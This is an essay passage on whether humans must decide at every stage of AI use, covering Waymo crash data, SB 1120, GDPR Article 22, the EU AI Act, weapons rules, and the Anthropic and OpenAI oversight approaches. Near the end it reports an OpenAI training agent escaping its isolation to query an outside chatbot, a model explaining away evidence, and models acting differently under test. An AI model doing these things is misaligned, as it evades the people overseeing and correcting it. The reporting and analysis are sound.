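Driverless taxis remove more human decisions than AI-supported screening does. Waymo runs cars with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The best independent comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, which summarises it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo also publishes its own comparisons.

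| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% fewer | – |
| Crashes that injured anyone | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | – | 95% fewer |

Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars are hard to compare, because people report only about half of all crashes, whereas driverless-car companies had to report even minor scrapes for most of the study period. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of driverless crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often. The first result is more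 informative, because it depends more on how the car itself drives.

The IIHS study is not wholly independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo's figure for serious injuries also rests on small numbers, about three crashes where the company would have expected 58. The newer figures do draw on much more driving than the 56.7 million miles in an earlier analysis by Waymo's staff, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

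These comparisons show that replacing the usual mix of human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, with Waymo's system was associated with far fewer injuries on the roads where Waymo operates. They don't show that a Waymo car is safer than an alert, sober driver. But a city can't limit its roads to its best drivers, so for many purposes the usual mix is the right comparison.

Smith thought that driving safely in a city would take judgement. Either driving takes less judgement than he supposed, or the cars have some, or engineers supplied enough in advance. Crash rates don't show which explanation is right, but they weaken the claim that a person must decide at the moment of use whenever a task seems to need judgement.

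The figures also don't show what would happen if a person sat in each car and supervised. Someone was supervising in 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes serious enough to report, but IIHS calculated a crash rate only for the driverless miles. It warns that supervising an automated car is monotonous, that attention fades and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A safety driver might still be worth having while a system is new and engineers don't yet know where it fails.

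People still make decisions about these cars at other stages, such as where they may operate and whether new software is ready. IIHS is most worried about monitoring. US companies must report their crashes but not how far their cars have driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders can't tell whether ten crashes involving a competitor's cars happened over a hundred thousand miles or ten million. Even a regulator with good judgement would have to decide whether to take one of those fleets off the road without knowing its crash rate.

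## What laws and developers' own rules require

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor could hardly consider all this in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal. Insurers' software may still approve a request by itself, as DWP's does with some benefit advances.

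Josh Becker, the state senator behind the bill, argued that AI should not replace the expertise and judgement of physicians. His argument is close to the claim that machines cannot judge, but the rule doesn't depend on that claim. California had already barred insurers' clerks from refusing care as medically unnecessary, even though clerks can exercise judgement. The law reserves these refusals for people with clinical training, so it excludes most people as well as all software.

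### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

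Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could seemingly avoid it by having somebody approve every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company would owe her the protections in Article 22, because the lender could say its own staff had made the decision and SCHUFA could say the lender had.

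A bank employee whose signature is mandatory would be in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, but the decision could still count as automated because the court looked at how much influence the score had. The court did not say how much influence makes a decision automated, which is awkward for a lender whose staff usually agree with a reliable score for good reasons.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, and its wording does not mention any deficiency in machines. The European Commission proposed an early version of the rule in 1990 to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, an interest they would still have if software judged perfectly. The Commission has recently proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still being negotiated after the AI Act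 changes became law.

### The EU AI Act and the last line of defence

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relies more on human supervision of AI systems than on human decisions in individual cases. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help to decide who receives benefits. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 therefore requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, but it does not usually require what they call a gate.

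For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. The authorities with the most power over a misidentified person may therefore have to do less checking than others.

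*Article 26* of the Act requires the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if it has reason to think normal use poses a serious risk. When police use a system to search recorded footage for a suspect, they generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

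The stated purpose of oversight in Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. The measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A safer system could therefore need less oversight, which would not follow if the purpose were to supply a judgement that machines can never have. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, the legal scholar who wrote with Baum about gates and switches, says the overseer is sometimes the "last line of defense". He gives the example of a radiologist who checks whether an AI system has misread a lung scan.

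The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company that wants to sell a high-risk system must still show that it managed the risks and chose suitable data, but the Act doesn't require a person to make each choice during training.

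The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards explaining how companies can comply. A company that follows these standards will be presumed to have met the corresponding duties.

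Those standards will largely determine whether the overseers do any good. Laux worries about a checklist that an employer could satisfy by handing someone two sheets of paper about bias and errors. He would want researchers to test afterwards whether the person could use the instructions, but admits this is slow and expensive. Article 14 asks that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but experiments give little reason to expect awareness to be enough.

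### Weapons and the word "appropriate"

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, a 2023 Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

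The directive's stated aim is to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. It doesn't define "appropriate", so the required level can vary between a missile-defence system with seconds to react and a drone searching for one vehicle. It also means two officers could disagree in good faith about whether a weapon complies.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, one of which keeps humans responsible for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They added that this responsibility should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle. An expert group then worked on elements of a possible new agreement and was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its draft of May 2025 called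 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", mainly so that attacks comply with the laws of war. "Context-appropriate" leaves roughly as much open as the American wording, and philosophical accounts of meaningful human control differ on exactly those points.

### Responsibility at every stage

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, comes closest to requiring humans at every stage. It asks governments to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle can always be attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A legal entity can be a company or a hospital, so a stage can meet this standard without a person making any decisions in it, provided a person or organisation is responsible for it. For example, a tribunal held Air Canada, a legal entity, responsible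 for its chatbot's false promise.

UNESCO's non-binding recommendation also allows people to hand over control in limited contexts because a machine works better, provided that people make that decision. The exception is life-and-death decisions, which as a rule "should not be ceded to AI systems". The recommendation gives accountability as the reason for keeping humans ultimately responsible.

| Text | Stage | What it requires of people | Main reason |
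|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Single cases | A clinician decides every refusal on grounds of medical necessity | Clinical competence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Single cases | A person takes part in significant decisions or, under some exceptions, steps in on request | Individual rights |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use and monitoring | Competent people can overrule or stop the system; two confirm a biometric match | Risk |
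| US weapons directive | Development, fielding and use | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgement | Risk of unintended attacks |
| UN guiding principles on weapons | Whole life cycle | Humans remain responsible | Accountability |
| UNESCO recommendation | Whole life cycle | A person or legal entity is responsible | Accountability |

These texts give little support to the view that a human must decide at every stage. The rules that require a person to take part in individual decisions apply at one stage, while those covering every stage require only responsibility.

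Many people want a human to make decisions about them, and not always because they expect better decisions. In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults about AI in hiring, and 71 per cent opposed letting AI make the final decision while 7 per cent favoured it. Yet 47 per cent thought AI would be better than humans at evaluating all applicants in the same way, and only 15 per cent thought it would be worse. In a companion survey, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI, although more people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes than to increase them. Both surveys predate most people's experience of chatbots, so opinions may have changed. Laux warns that involving a human to satisfy this preference can create misplaced trust, because studies find that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that human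 may be ineffective.

### Anthropic's reason for keeping people in charge

AI developers also write rules for both their staff and their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, that describes at length the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic says it uses the document in training and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

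In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare guiding a model with clear rules and relying on its judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to talk a model out of, but they fail in situations that nobody anticipated. Good judgement can adapt to such situations but is less predictable. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement, and compare Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist. Their case against rules is much like Aristotle's, except that they expect a machine to correct the rules where they fail.

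Askell and Carlsmith also have a reason specific to training. A model taught always to recommend professional help for emotional topics, even when this does the person no good, might learn more broadly that it is the kind of thing that protects itself before it helps the person in front of it. They therefore keep a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving serious help with a biological weapon, and explain the reasons for most other guidance.

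Anthropic plainly does not assume in its constitution for Claude that AI cannot judge. It wants Claude to combine "genuine care" with practical wisdom, which is almost exactly what Brian Cantwell Smith thought AI lacked. Whether Claude has this judgement is a separate question, because describing a quality in a training document does not produce it.

Askell and Carlsmith nonetheless ask Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and for now to put this above its other ethical values. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent. But if the appropriate people want to stop, correct or retrain it, it should not resist by lying, sabotage or escape. Their reason is that humans "can't yet verify" whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough for people to trust its judgement with a given set of actions or powers.

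They support this by considering four possibilities. If the model has good values and accepts oversight, little is lost. If it has bad values and accepts oversight, people can avert a disaster. If it has good values and resists oversight, things may turn out well, but only by luck. If it has bad values and resists oversight, the result could be catastrophic.

The argument has the same form as the one about when to treat for sepsis. Let *b* be the probability that the model's values are bad, *L* the loss from holding back a good model, and *D* the damage from a bad one that resists. Accepting oversight has the lower expected cost when *b* × *D* is greater than (1 − *b*) × *L*, or

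*b* > *L* / (*L* + *D*).

If the damage would be 999 times as great as the loss, oversight is worth having whenever the chance of bad values is above one in 1,000. Nobody can currently show that the chance is lower than that. The calculation assumes the people in charge notice the problem and stop the model in time. If they catch only half the disasters, the benefit of oversight halves and the threshold roughly doubles, to about one in 500.

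### Absent judgement and unverified judgement

Askell and Carlsmith argue for overseeing Claude for much the same reason that a hospital supervises a newly qualified surgeon. She may already be better than her supervisor, but the hospital has not yet seen enough of her work to know. If Claude discovers evidence of a large fraud during a task, they advise caution, "not because Claude's reasoning is inherently worse than a human's", but because Claude often sees only part of the situation, cannot always check a claim or consult a colleague, and may be the target of a deception. The same mistake could also recur across many conversations.

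People who think AI cannot judge and people who think its judgement is only unverified would both supervise it for now, but they differ on what could end the supervision. If AI is incapable of judgement in principle, a good record cannot show otherwise. If its judgement is only unverified, better tests and a longer record should justify giving a system more freedom, and Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's latitude to grow in this way.

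People have to decide the cases that need judgement if an AI system has none. If the system may have judgement but nobody has verified it, the system can decide most cases, provided that somebody inspects its record and can stop it. Claude's constitution asks for the second arrangement, and most of Claude's work goes ahead without anyone approving each step.

Verification will be difficult. Good results on short cases could give false reassurance, since Mythos 5 explained away evidence during a long task that its copies mostly recognised when shown each piece separately. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is presumably why the constitution includes an instruction for Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed.

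The constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on oversight, so the company that decides whether the model has passed also earns money from giving Claude more to do. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this commercial interest and hope to make it easier for outsiders to trust the company's conduct. They also admit that they may be restricting a trustworthy model in ways they would regret if they could verify its values. While the tests remain poor, Anthropic could harm the public by trusting a model too soon or harm the model by restricting it needlessly.

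### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI places human review at the points where a model gains wider access to the world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to customers. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The most detailed account from outside the company is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

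OpenAI changes its safeguards at each stage because the risks change. During research, it keeps models off the internet and monitors them, since it does not think alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm. Models that staff use for ordinary work can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI tests their behaviour before allowing this. Before a public release it runs further tests, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is cautious because nobody can yet rely on models to behave safely, not because it claims that machines cannot judge.

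Reviews between stages leave much of the oversight to software. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has strict controls during training partly because models take many actions that no person looks at individually. On 20 September, for example, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An automated monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI had a human on the loop, but as part of its remedy, monitoring is now meant to halt a job automatically when it detects internet access, without waiting for a person.

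Senior people decide about releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a safety committee of the board oversees those decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. That would add a checkpoint within training, although OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation.

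A review that never delays anything is hard to tell from a formality. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. He said the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice, and on other occasions had asked for more information before a final review. The two delay requests don't show that the committee was right either time, or that it caught everything it should have, but they suggest that its members have done more than approve what was put in front of them.
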